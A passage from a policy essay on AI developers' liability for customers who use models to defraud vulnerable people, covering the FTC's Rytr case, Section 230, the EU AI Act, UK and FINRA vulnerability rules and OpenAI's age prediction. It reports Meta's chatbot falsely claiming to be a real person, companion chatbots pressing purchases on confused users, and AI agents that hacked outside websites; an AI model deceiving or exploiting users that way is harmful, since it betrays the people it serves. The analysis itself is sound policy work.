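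She does know the phone number on the letter. If she or her daughter reports it to the FTC and the agency passes it on, a developer could search its recent requests for it. If such a search matched 30% of abusers and one honest customer in 1,000, it would identify about 26 abusers among the 286 accounts that remained after the second review, and most likely nobody else. The fraudster could avoid this by adding the number after the model has finished, and the developer has to search before it deletes the text. But the WhatsApp lead shows that outside information can expose a network, and messaging services, banks and phone companies hear from victims far more often than AI developers do.

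A developer can also respond to weak evidence with a measure milder than a ban. It could have the model state in every letter written for the 10,094 flagged accounts whether the reader will have to pay anything, which would not harm the charity. It could ask the 286 accounts that remain after review for a charity number or an insurance licence and check it against the public register. The makers of the fake bar card would have sent a forgery or somebody else's number, so the developer would also have to contact the organisation using the details on the register. Anthropic already runs verification programmes for customers who want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology work. A charity that passed a similar check could write to the bereaved without being flagged again every month.

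## When a toolmaker answers for what its customers do

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to close a predator's account. Whether a developer can be held legally liable for leaving the account open depends on how closely it was involved in the harm.

A developer *causes* harm if its own product deceives the victim, as Meta's chatbot did when it assured Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real person. It *helps knowingly* if its employees learn that a customer is defrauding widows and keep serving him, as the list brokers did with the senders of prize letters. It has *reason to know* if the facts it holds would lead a sensible person to suspect fraud, even if no employee did, as might happen if an account set off a dozen fraud warnings that nobody opened. It only *supplies a tool* that someone could misuse if, for example, a fraudster asks for a condolence letter and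 reveals nothing else.

Few people object to holding a toolmaker liable for causing harm or knowingly helping others cause it, and few would hold it liable merely for supplying a tool. The dispute is mostly about whether it should be liable when it had reason to know that customers would use the tool to do harm. In the US, this dispute has centred on a small company that sold a writing tool.

### Rytr

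In 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled against a clothing company that had falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops that bought the clothes knew the truth, but the labels let them deceive shoppers. This became the theory of *means and instrumentalities*, under which a supplier is liable for giving others the means to deceive.

The FTC applied the theory to Rytr, whose AI writing service offered 43 uses, including emails, blogs and "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint* of September 2024, a user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog smelled better and shed less, details the user had not supplied. A subscriber paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews, and 24 subscribers had generated more than 10,000 each. One of them produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced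 over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute.

The FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means of deception and of an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commissioners voted 3–2 for an order that banned it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. The Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of consumer groups, also wanted Rytr to restrict requests that were plainly for reviews in bulk. The FTC (2024) rejected this as unnecessary in its replies to public comments. It told industry critics that the case rested on its particular facts, including the huge volumes of reviews, and didn't make every review generator illegal.

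Both dissenting commissioners thought the case threatened useful technology. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that people can also write false advertisements with pencils and word processors. He would hold a company liable for supplying a tool with lawful uses only if the company knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the tool to deceive. One of his examples is a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another firm, knew the firm was using the name to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

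Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the reviews. She saw them as drafts. For example, a dog owner who reads that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her own dog now sheds more, and write a more informative review.

Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman. In December 2025 he and the only other remaining commissioner voted 2–0 to set the order aside, after the White House told the agency to look for past orders that burdened AI innovation. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* notes that in 25 years the FTC has reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify it.

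In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners identified three situations in which a supplier can be liable, and found none of them in the complaint:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. The FTC had alleged only that Rytr's customers might have used its tool to create some.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool could also help an honest reviewer write a first draft.
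- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law. The figures on heavy users came closest, but the FTC hadn't alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone deceived people with the reviews, or even published them.

The commissioners also rejected the unfairness charge because the FTC hadn't shown that substantial injury was likely or that it would outweigh the tool's benefits.

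The best argument for setting the order aside is that the 2024 theory had no clear limit. Under that theory, a developer could break the law by offering any feature that fraudsters like, and writing condolence letters may well be one. The charity that runs free grief groups would then lose a useful tool because of what strangers did with it.

Unlike a pencil, however, Rytr's software supplied the words, including the shampoo's invented effects. It's also hard to imagine why an honest person would need 39,200 first drafts about replica goods in a month. The commissioners overstated the complaint when they cited it as acknowledging that the tool could create "an editable first draft". The paragraph they cited mentions only genuine-sounding reviews produced quickly and with little effort.

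The FTC's evidence of heavy use was that about 630 subscribers had each generated more than 100 reviews, but the agency challenged the whole feature. It might have met Ferguson's test if it had found some of the heaviest users' reviews online and shown that Rytr had seen how many those users generated. A limit on volume would then have stopped most of the abuse and let honest reviewers keep using the tool. No court ruled on either version of the case, so state attorneys general can still try the 2024 theory under their own consumer laws.

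Under the 2025 order, a developer whose model writes an ordinary condolence letter faces little risk of FTC action. A company selling something like FraudGPT could be liable, because a tool built for fraud has almost no honest use. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026) describes a harder case. Ben Winters, who directs CFA's work on AI, told the Senate that ChatGPT had readily written scam text messages aimed at someone with suspected dementia. An employee who read such a request would have reason to know what the customer wanted. But normally no employee sees it, and US courts have not settled whether a company "knows" what its model has processed.

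### The impersonation proposal

The FTC also tried to put a reason-to-know test into a rule. In 2022 it proposed to ban supplying the means of impersonating a business or government agency, whether or not the supplier knew about the impersonation. Companies objected that they would be liable for frauds they knew nothing about. In March 2024 the FTC published the final rule without that provision and, the same day, proposed a narrower version that would have covered anyone who supplied goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer would use them for impersonation. The FTC gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text.

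The FTC argued that the narrower provision would cost companies nothing, because the conduct was already illegal. But a rule would have made it easier for the agency to recover victims' money in federal court, which the Supreme Court had made much harder in 2021. Six industry and policy groups raised objections, which the FTC listed in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Several asked whether companies would have to look for misuse, what that would cost, and whether it would discourage useful products. In the same notice, in December 2024, before the change of administration, the FTC decided not to proceed with the provision "at this time".

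The provision still seems to be shelved. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 lists the impersonation rule among its current rulemakings, but the notice that followed in September is about platforms that optimise advertisements, such as search engines and social media. Comments were due by November 30, according to PRIA's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*. A developer whose model only writes a fraudster's letter appears to fall outside the new inquiry.

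### Advertising platforms and Section 230

Advertising platforms have a defence that AI developers may lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally stops US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post, including their advertisements.

In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), people who had bought goods through scam advertisements on Facebook sued Meta. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 blocked their claims of negligence and unfair competition. But it let their contract claims go back to the trial court, because Meta's terms of service had arguably promised action against harmful content, and a company has to keep its own promises.

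That route wouldn't help a widow who receives a fraudster's letter. She has no contract with the developer, and its usage policy binds the fraudster but contains no promise to her. The ruling also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Two newer suits take different legal approaches. In April 2026 CFA sued Meta on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, DC, accusing the company of knowingly allowing scam advertisements, profiting from them and misleading users about its safeguards. In July, Winters described the suit as ongoing. Santa Clara County is suing under California's False Advertising Law, and its complaint details how Meta's software selects and rewrites advertisements. The software's role matters because Section 230 protects a company only for content that somebody else provided. Both suits are less than a year old, so neither offers much guidance yet.

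The same distinction could hurt AI developers, because a model composes the letter itself. In its comments on the impersonation proposal, the think tank TechFreedom raised the possibility that Section 230 covers some AI tools. That is at least arguable if a customer supplies the false claim and the model only corrects the grammar, but much less convincing if the model invents the dead uncle and his estate.

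Congress could instead impose a duty directly. The Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct (SCAM) Act would require online platforms to take reasonable steps against fraudulent advertisements and strengthen enforcement by the FTC and the states. The Alliance for Retired Americans' *Combating Online Scams* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties. The bill was still before Congress in June. It covers platforms and their advertisements, so a developer whose model writes letters or phone scripts would have no new duty under it.

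### How the EU divides the duty

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a prohibited AI system on the market, brings it into service or uses it. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to exploit people with dementia can therefore break the Act, and so can the chatbot's developer if the system it offers is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. The developer's responsibility doesn't depend only on what it knew about a particular customer.

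Under the European Commission's guidelines on the bans, developers should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee. They should also forbid prohibited uses in their terms and tell customers how to use the system properly. Customers must not use it in prohibited ways or get round the safeguards. If the annuity seller tricks a model into picking out confused clients, he bears most of the blame, but the developer is also to blame if the model picks them out whenever a seller asks for "easy closers".

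Under EU law, a customer that builds a companion app on a developer's API and sells it under its own name is normally the provider of that app, and using someone else's model doesn't excuse it from a provider's duties. The developer is the provider of the underlying model and has to give the customer documentation about what the model can and can't do.

Breaching these duties leads to fines, not compensation for victims. A new EU directive on product liability extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses. A family might therefore have a claim if a defective companion chatbot contributed to a lonely man's suicide, but not if it only persuaded him to hand over his savings.

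### The advantage of not knowing

If liability depends on what a developer knows, the developer may prefer not to check how customers use its models. Two early internet rulings created a similar incentive. In 1991 a US court found that CompuServe, which hadn't reviewed the newsletters on its service, wasn't liable for a defamatory one. Four years later another court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it screened what people wrote. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that companies wouldn't be penalized for screening.

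An AI developer could face the same problem. In the earlier example of a million accounts, reviewers wrongly cleared nine of the 95 abusers the detector had flagged. A widow robbed by one of the nine could show that the developer's software had flagged him and that an employee had cleared him. A developer with no detector would have caught none of the 100 abusers, but it would also have created no such record.

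The suits against Meta may discourage other companies from measuring how often scammers use their products. Much of what the public knows about scams on Meta's platforms comes from internal documents in which employees estimated how many there were, and an executive at another company could respond by asking for fewer estimates.

Under a reason-to-know test, a company can't escape liability by leaving its warnings unread. But it can still avoid producing warnings, or sell contracts under which it keeps no text. Hospitals have good reasons to want those contracts, so a court couldn't treat offering them as proof of bad faith. The test is also harder to apply to OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, through which the company learns only the type and severity of a risk. If a court decided that "fraud, severe" was enough to give OpenAI reason to know, the company would have an incentive to make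 the system less sensitive.

Developers sometimes act against this incentive. US law requires online services to report child abuse images they find but not to search for them, and Anthropic searches anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish accounts of scam networks that they could have kept quiet about. But almost everybody wants companies to act in these cases. A predatory insurance agency pays its bill every month and may not be breaking any obvious law, so a developer has much less reason to investigate it.

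### Rules that reward looking

One remedy is a *duty of reasonable monitoring*, under which a court judges a developer by what it did to find abuse rather than by what it knew. Consumer Reports (2024) argued in its comment on Rytr that the FTC Act already works this way. In nearly a hundred data-security cases since 2005, the FTC has held companies responsible for failing to guard against foreseeable attacks by others. It also won a case against Qchex, a website that let customers create cheques on any bank account without adequately verifying that the account was theirs. A federal appeals court upheld that result in 2010.

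Qchex is the best precedent for holding a developer responsible, but an imperfect one, because Qchex also delivered the cheques. An AI developer usually supplies only the text of a letter, and the customer has to send it.

Consumer Reports doesn't want companies to pay for every misuse. It would expect them to take only measures that cost less than the harm they prevent, and to take more of them where a product's design makes abuse likely. In the example of a million accounts, if an employee costs $40 an hour and spends ten minutes on each of the 10,094 flagged accounts, the reviews would cost about $67,000. Checking a licence or charity number for the 286 accounts that remain might cost $50 each, or $14,300. The checks would pay for themselves if they saved 17 widows from losing $5,000 each, not counting software costs or the trouble to honest customers.

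A duty to make reasonable checks for misuse could have large uncounted drawbacks. Developers' employees would read messages from hospices and funeral directors who had done nothing wrong. Developers would find it harder to offer zero-retention contracts, and the expense would burden a small developer more than OpenAI. They also couldn't check open-weight models running on private machines, so some fraudsters would switch to those. And "reasonable" is vague, because after a widow has lost her house, almost any check the developer skipped can look reasonable.

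Another remedy is to protect companies that look for misuse. A law could stop a victim from using a warning as proof that the developer knew about misuse, if the developer had investigated the warning promptly and in good faith. Similarly, under the EU's Digital Services Act, services that host other people's content don't lose their protection from liability merely because they search for illegal material, though they can lose it if they find some and leave it up. US banks have stronger protection. They must report suspicious transactions, and the law shields them from being sued over the reports.

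If the law shields developers from liability, the widow robbed by one of the nine wrongly cleared abusers might recover nothing from the developer. A shield for reporting can also produce too many reports. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could pursue. If developers reported every flagged account, the police would receive about a hundred reports on honest customers for each one on an abuser. Shielding developers without requiring anything of them can let them do too little, just as Section 230 protected platforms that made no effort along with those that did.

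Under *strict liability*, a developer would have to pay for a customer's fraud whether or not it knew about it, so it would gain nothing by staying ignorant. This rule would compensate more victims than any other. But developers would probably respond by stopping their models from writing any letters to the bereaved, or by serving only large customers who could reimburse them, and small charities would be among the first to lose access.

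A narrower rule would require developers to act on outside reports, for instance by searching their stored text for a phone number that a victim had reported and investigating any match. A developer couldn't avoid learning about reported misuse by switching off its detector, and it wouldn't have to read everybody's messages. But it would act only after somebody had lost money or at least complained, and competitors might file false reports about each other. The developer would also need to have kept the text, so the law would have to set a minimum retention period and decide which customers are exempt.

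New York's proposed Fraudulent Social Media Advertising Prevention Act would penalise platforms that fail to enforce their own anti-fraud policies. On its own, that penalty would reward platforms for writing weak policies. The bill partly avoids this by also requiring platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent content. An AI law would need a similar minimum requirement, such as a duty to investigate repeated fraud warnings, along with protection for developers that investigate properly and still make a mistake. If a hundred customers were abusers, a developer that properly investigated them and wrongly cleared nine would then be safer from liability than one that never looked.

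## Should AI developers look for vulnerable people, or for those who target them?

US and EU law leave developers a lot of freedom to decide how hard they look for misuse, so what they ought to do is partly a moral question. The case for a duty to look rests on four premises:

1. Preying on vulnerable people does grave harm.
2. AI developers contribute to that harm.
3. They can detect some of it.
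4. Looking for it costs less than it saves.

A sceptic can accept that the harm is grave and still doubt that AI contributes much to it. *Gillibrand Cracks Down On AI Scams Against Seniors* (2026), from the office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, puts older Americans' losses to scams in 2025 at nearly $8 billion. AI-related scams accounted for just over $350 million of that, or less than 5%, though this leaves out cases where nobody noticed the AI. The average loss was $39,000, which a retired person has little chance of earning back. Still, AI's small share of the recorded losses is a good reason to ask whether banks or advertising platforms could prevent more of the harm than AI developers.

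A developer might also say that the fraudster would have written his letter anyway, or used somebody else's model. That usually isn't a good excuse. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang knew other drivers. But the driver knows about the robbery, whereas a developer whose model writes a condolence letter normally doesn't know about the fraud. The developer contributes much more when its model talks to a lonely man for weeks, so a duty to look should be stronger for companion chatbots than for letter-writing.

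Honest and predatory requests can be identical, and false alarms outnumber abusers, so developers cannot have a duty to catch every abuser. That does not rule out a duty to look where abuse is easiest to find, such as in a customer's instructions to a chatbot.

The premise about cost is the hardest to defend, because a banned fraudster can move to another model and carry on. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the reviews and licence checks cost about $81,000 and exposed 86 abusers. If nine in ten switched models, the checks would have stopped about nine people, and would pay for themselves only if each of the nine would otherwise have taken about $9,000. A romance scammer can easily take that much from one victim. But this calculation leaves out the harm to honest customers, such as a hospice whose letters a stranger reads. The premise is probably true when a developer looks for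 abusive customers and has a good lead, but it is much more doubtful when the developer looks for vulnerable people.

### Two different searches

A developer looking for predatory customers examines businesses that opened an account and accepted a usage policy. It looks at their conduct, including what they sell, how they choose recipients and what they tell the model to say. A business that is wrongly suspected can show its licence or appeal.

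To look for vulnerable recipients, a developer has to work out that a particular person is grieving or has dementia, often from what somebody else has written about them. That person never agreed to a contract with the developer, may not know the developer exists, and can't appeal against a judgement they never hear about.

Guessing that somebody has dementia is a serious intrusion on their privacy. EU data-protection law gives health information special protection, which very likely covers such a guess. OpenAI forbids its customers to infer sensitive attributes of individuals, so it would need a good reason to make such inferences itself about the people those customers write to.

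Adults are also entitled to make their own decisions, including bad ones. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act presumes that an adult has capacity until somebody shows otherwise. Software that quietly made purchases harder for anyone who seemed confused would reverse that presumption. If the software relied on a detector as weak as the one described earlier, most of the people it obstructed would have capacity.

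Flagging a user as vulnerable can do harm even when the flag is correct. Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers* (2025) reports that embarrassment and fear of being treated differently discourage people from telling financial firms about their circumstances. A man who learns that a chatbot has marked him as impaired may stop confiding in it, even about a caller who is trying to get his savings.

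A developer that scored its users for signs of dementia or grief would create a list like the one Datamasters sold, with the users' own words attached. A hacker, a dishonest employee or a later owner of the company could misuse it, even if the scores were inaccurate.

A good argument for searching for vulnerable people anyway is that those who most need protection are the least likely to ask for it. A man who doesn't know he has dementia can't report it. But a company can often protect him without knowing about his illness. Thongbue Wongbandue would have been safer if Meta had stopped its chatbot from telling any user that it was a real person, and Meta could have applied that rule without assessing his memory.

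A developer can't entirely separate looking for vulnerable people from looking for those who target them. If a customer's companion chatbot is exploiting people, some of the evidence will be in what those people write. The developer can limit the intrusion by first checking the customer's instructions to the chatbot, and reading conversations only if those instructions look suspicious. It can then record what the chatbot did and leave out any judgement about the user's health.

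### Age prediction for teenagers

OpenAI already looks for one group of users who need extra protection. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

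ChatGPT restricts content such as romantic role-play and graphic violence if the model estimates that a user may be a teenager, or if OpenAI isn't confident either way. An adult placed in the teenage version by mistake can prove their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. After this check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

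ChatGPT's age-detection system sometimes mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who objected to giving more personal details to get out.

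The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, found worse problems. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Testers may not use ChatGPT as real 13-year-olds do, but it's hard to excuse a system that doesn't act on such a plain statement. Alerts to parents were also unreliable. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations.

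Predicting dementia would be even harder. An identity card can settle a dispute about age, but a healthy woman of 80 has no document to prove that she isn't confused. Parents have legal authority over a 15-year-old, but a daughter has none over her mother unless a court or a power of attorney grants it. Teenagers grow out of the restricted version, while an adult wrongly judged to have dementia might have to keep proving that she was well.

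In *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI also puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict, a choice it hasn't made for adults. Its chart of protections, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, has one column for teenagers and one for adults, for whom the model should balance safety, helpfulness and autonomy. The chart has no column for vulnerable adults, so under these settings a man with dementia gets the same version as a healthy 30-year-old.

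### What senators have asked

In February 2026 the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), Republican Rick Scott and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the FTC to review how chatbots affect older adults and people with disabilities. The FTC had already ordered makers of companion chatbots to supply information about their users by age, but its order divided people under 25 into several groups and put everyone else in one. The senators asked for more detailed data on older people, and for a staff briefing by February 27. They added that they respected older adults' "autonomy and decision-making power".

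No reply from the FTC appears to be public. On September 30 the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, but declined to say more. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) mentions AI agents that had hacked outside websites but does not mention older people.

Gillibrand and Senator Mark Kelly also wrote to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, in letters published in July (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). They asked how many users were in each age group up to 85 and over, whether chatbots check for signs of confusion, and whether a company can alert a relative and how that would affect the user's privacy. They requested answers by August 31.

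Only one of the 11 safeguard questions is about how a company prevents its AI from helping people scam older or disabled adults. Most of the others concern vulnerable people who use the chatbot themselves. That emphasis makes sense in a letter about companions, but a company could respond by monitoring every confused user and still do nothing about a customer who uses its AI to target widows.

### Vulnerable customers of British financial firms

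The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has had to decide how hard banks, insurers and investment firms should look for vulnerable customers. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines them as people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm doesn't take enough care. The circumstances include poor health, events such as a new caring role, and difficulty with reading or numbers. In October 2020, 53% of UK adults had at least one such characteristic, so the definition is too broad for a bank to use in deciding whom to watch.

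The Financial Conduct Authority tells firms' staff to respond when a customer mentions a need, when her file records one, or when they see clear signs, such as her repeatedly asking them to repeat things. Staff should then gently encourage her to say more, but the regulator doesn't expect them to search for vulnerable people. One method it suggests is to explain how the firm will use what she tells them, and then either get her consent or check whether she objects. The guidance is much stricter about predators. A firm whose business model intentionally exploits vulnerable people clearly breaches the regulator's principles.

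In *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), the regulator found that only four in ten vulnerable consumers had told any financial firm about their circumstances, and that 19% felt encouraged to. Among firms with stockbroking clients, 49% had identified no vulnerable customers, which is hard to believe given how many people the definition covers. But of the consumers who did tell a firm, 58% said it had made changes as a result.

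Credit Connect reports that 44% of vulnerable customers had negative experiences, compared with 33% of other customers. This gap doesn't prove that the rules have failed. People who are ill or in debt often need more from a bank, so they have more chances to be disappointed, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the rules. Panayi's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* reports that a later review of 38 firms, including sellers of funeral plans, also found that firms could improve how they identify vulnerable customers.

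Some British banks and building societies now use AI to help spot signs of vulnerability, and the regulator lists this as good practice. A bank is better placed to do this than an AI developer because it can ring the customer and ask.

A developer could adopt the British rule in its own chat app. Under it, if a user writes that he has had a stroke and gets confused, the chatbot should take more care with him, but the company needn't search everyone's messages for signs of a stroke. The rule does little to protect people who receive letters written with its model, because the developer has no contact with them.

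### Trusted contacts and temporary holds

US stockbrokers have two tools that depend less on recognising impairment. Under the rules of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, a broker must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a *trusted contact*, a person the firm can call if it is worried about a customer. A broker may also put a temporary hold on a withdrawal if it suspects financial exploitation. The SEC (2016), the federal securities regulator, describes both tools in a notice it published for comment.

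Suppose a widow asks her broker to send $80,000 to a lawyer who promises to release an inheritance. The broker can delay the payment and call her son, whom she named as her contact before her husband died. The payment itself is suspicious, so the broker doesn't need to diagnose grief or dementia. Age does matter, though, because according to Bressler's *FINRA proposes rule changes designed to help member firms combat financial exploitation*, holds are available for seniors and for other customers whom the firm reasonably believes are impaired.

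There is fairly good evidence that such powers work. In *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022) studied a 2016 model law that gave financial professionals more freedom to report suspected abuse and hold payments. States adopted it at different times, so the economists could compare trends in states with and without the law. According to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, they estimated that the law cut abuse by 15%, with the largest benefit for isolated people and no increase in complaints or misuse of the powers.

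The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the research, *Deputization*, found a fall of only 4% to 6% in suspected cases. Umar told Financial Planning, in *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases*, that the results are relative, meaning that cases grew more slowly in states with the law than in states without it. The FBI's separate figures for financial crimes against elderly people also fell, which is evidence that the reduction was real and not just the result of advisers dealing with more cases privately and reporting fewer to the Treasury.

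The model law allows firms to step in, but doesn't reward them for doing so or punish them for doing nothing. Its apparent success suggests that permission is sometimes enough to get companies to protect people. Stockbrokers may be unusually willing, though, because they want to keep the client's money in the account. An AI developer has no such reason to protect someone who isn't its customer.

Holds can also do harm. A widow may need the money for a funeral, and her trusted contact may be the person stealing from her. In August 2026 FINRA proposed raising the maximum hold from 55 to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks, when the authorities need more time. It also proposed a shorter delay, which it calls a "speed bump", for suspected fraud against customers of any age. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* quotes Chris Iacovella, head of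 the American Securities Association, objecting to an earlier draft. He warned against "months-long freezes" and intrusive data collection for customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Controls at other companies

A payment hold can stop a fraud whether the fraudster used ChatGPT, an open-weight model or no AI at all. The table compares payment holds with controls at other steps.

| Control | What the company can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
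|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of data-broker records | The traits a buyer asks for | Selection from commercial lists | Death notices, and people who never ask for deletion |
| Advertiser verification | Who is paying for the advertisement | Fraudsters who hide their identity | Letters, phone calls and licensed sellers |
| Bank or broker delay | The amount, the payee and the customer's usual habits | A large payment before it leaves | Cash handed over in person, and small regular payments |
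| Checks by the AI developer | Instructions and wording, plus replies to a chatbot | Automated writing and conversation | Innocent-looking requests and open-weight models |

California's Delete Act lets residents tell all data brokers to delete their personal information in a single request. Brokers have started processing these requests, according to CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy agency. The agency has also taken action against more than a dozen brokers for failing to register. Any resident can use the system, so people don't have to identify themselves as vulnerable to benefit. But someone with dementia probably won't know about it unless a relative helps, and fraudsters can still find bereaved people through death notices in newspapers. It's too early to tell whether Californians receive fewer scam letters because of the Act.

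Verifying advertisers would make it harder for a fraudster to return under a new name after a ban. It would do little about the annuity seller, who would pass the check with his real name and licence.

Banks have the best chance of stopping a large one-off fraud, because they see the payment before it goes out. They can still fail if a caller has coached the victim on what to say. They are also unlikely to question a lonely man's payments of $400 a month to a chatbot companion service, which look like any other subscription. Only the service and the developer can see how the chatbot persuades him to keep paying, so the case for a developer's duty is strongest in situations like his.

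### What older people want

The National Council on Aging's *Scroll, Click, Scam* (2026) describes focus groups with adults aged 55 and over in Phoenix, Detroit and Westchester County, New York. All the participants had experienced an online scam or knew somebody who had. At first, many thought that scams were impossible to control and that people had to protect themselves. They also said that shame keeps victims silent, especially after romance scams. One participant said that victims are "horrifically embarrassed" and feel dumb.

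Participants' views changed after they learned about Meta's advertising practices, including its own estimates of its role in scams and its leniency towards advertisers who spend a lot. They then supported checks on advertisers and an independent oversight body funded by the platforms. "They should know their customers, just like banks," said one participant from Westchester County. Participants preferred standards like those in other industries to broad government regulation.

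This evidence is limited. The council is an advocacy group, and participants heard damaging facts about one company before they gave their final opinions. The groups discussed social media platforms, not AI developers, and the council doesn't say whether any participants had dementia. Even so, the groups supported measures that apply to advertisers and platforms, and none of these measures requires a company to work out which of its users are lonely or confused.

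### What developers could do without profiling recipients

Developers could ask every customer that sends bulk messages or runs a chatbot to complete the audience declaration suggested earlier. The customer could be required to state who will receive the messages, how it found them and what they will have to pay. The charity might answer that it writes to recently bereaved people who signed up at a hospice, and that its groups are free. The annuity seller would have to say that he bought a list of widows over 75. The developer would learn about the group as a whole, but not anybody's name or diagnosis.

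Some customers would give a vague answer such as "the general public". A letter-writing app would also have to pass the questions on to its users, because the app's owner doesn't know who will receive each letter. To limit the burden on small customers, the developer could ask for evidence only when a customer declares a vulnerable audience and also asks for money.

Developers could also test a customer's chatbot on simulated users. If a companion service's instructions look suspicious, the developer could run them with one user who keeps forgetting what he has bought, another who has just lost his wife and a third who is well. If the chatbot pushes a $400 package hardest on the forgetful user, the developer has evidence against the service without reading any real person's messages. Simulated users may not behave much like people with dementia, so a good result wouldn't prove that the chatbot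 was safe, but a bad one would justify asking the customer for an explanation.

Other protections could apply to everyone. A developer could forbid chatbots from claiming to be human or inventing deadlines for a purchase. It could also train models to refuse when a seller asks which people on his list seem confused. These rules take nothing away from a healthy buyer, and they protect a buyer with dementia without anyone having to find out about his condition.

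Developers of companion chatbots could borrow the idea of a trusted contact from stockbrokers and make it optional. A man could name his sister while he is well and choose what would prompt a message to her, such as spending more than $200 in a week. The app wouldn't need to judge his mental state or show her his conversations. This wouldn't help people who have nobody to name, and companion chatbots probably attract more of them than most products do.
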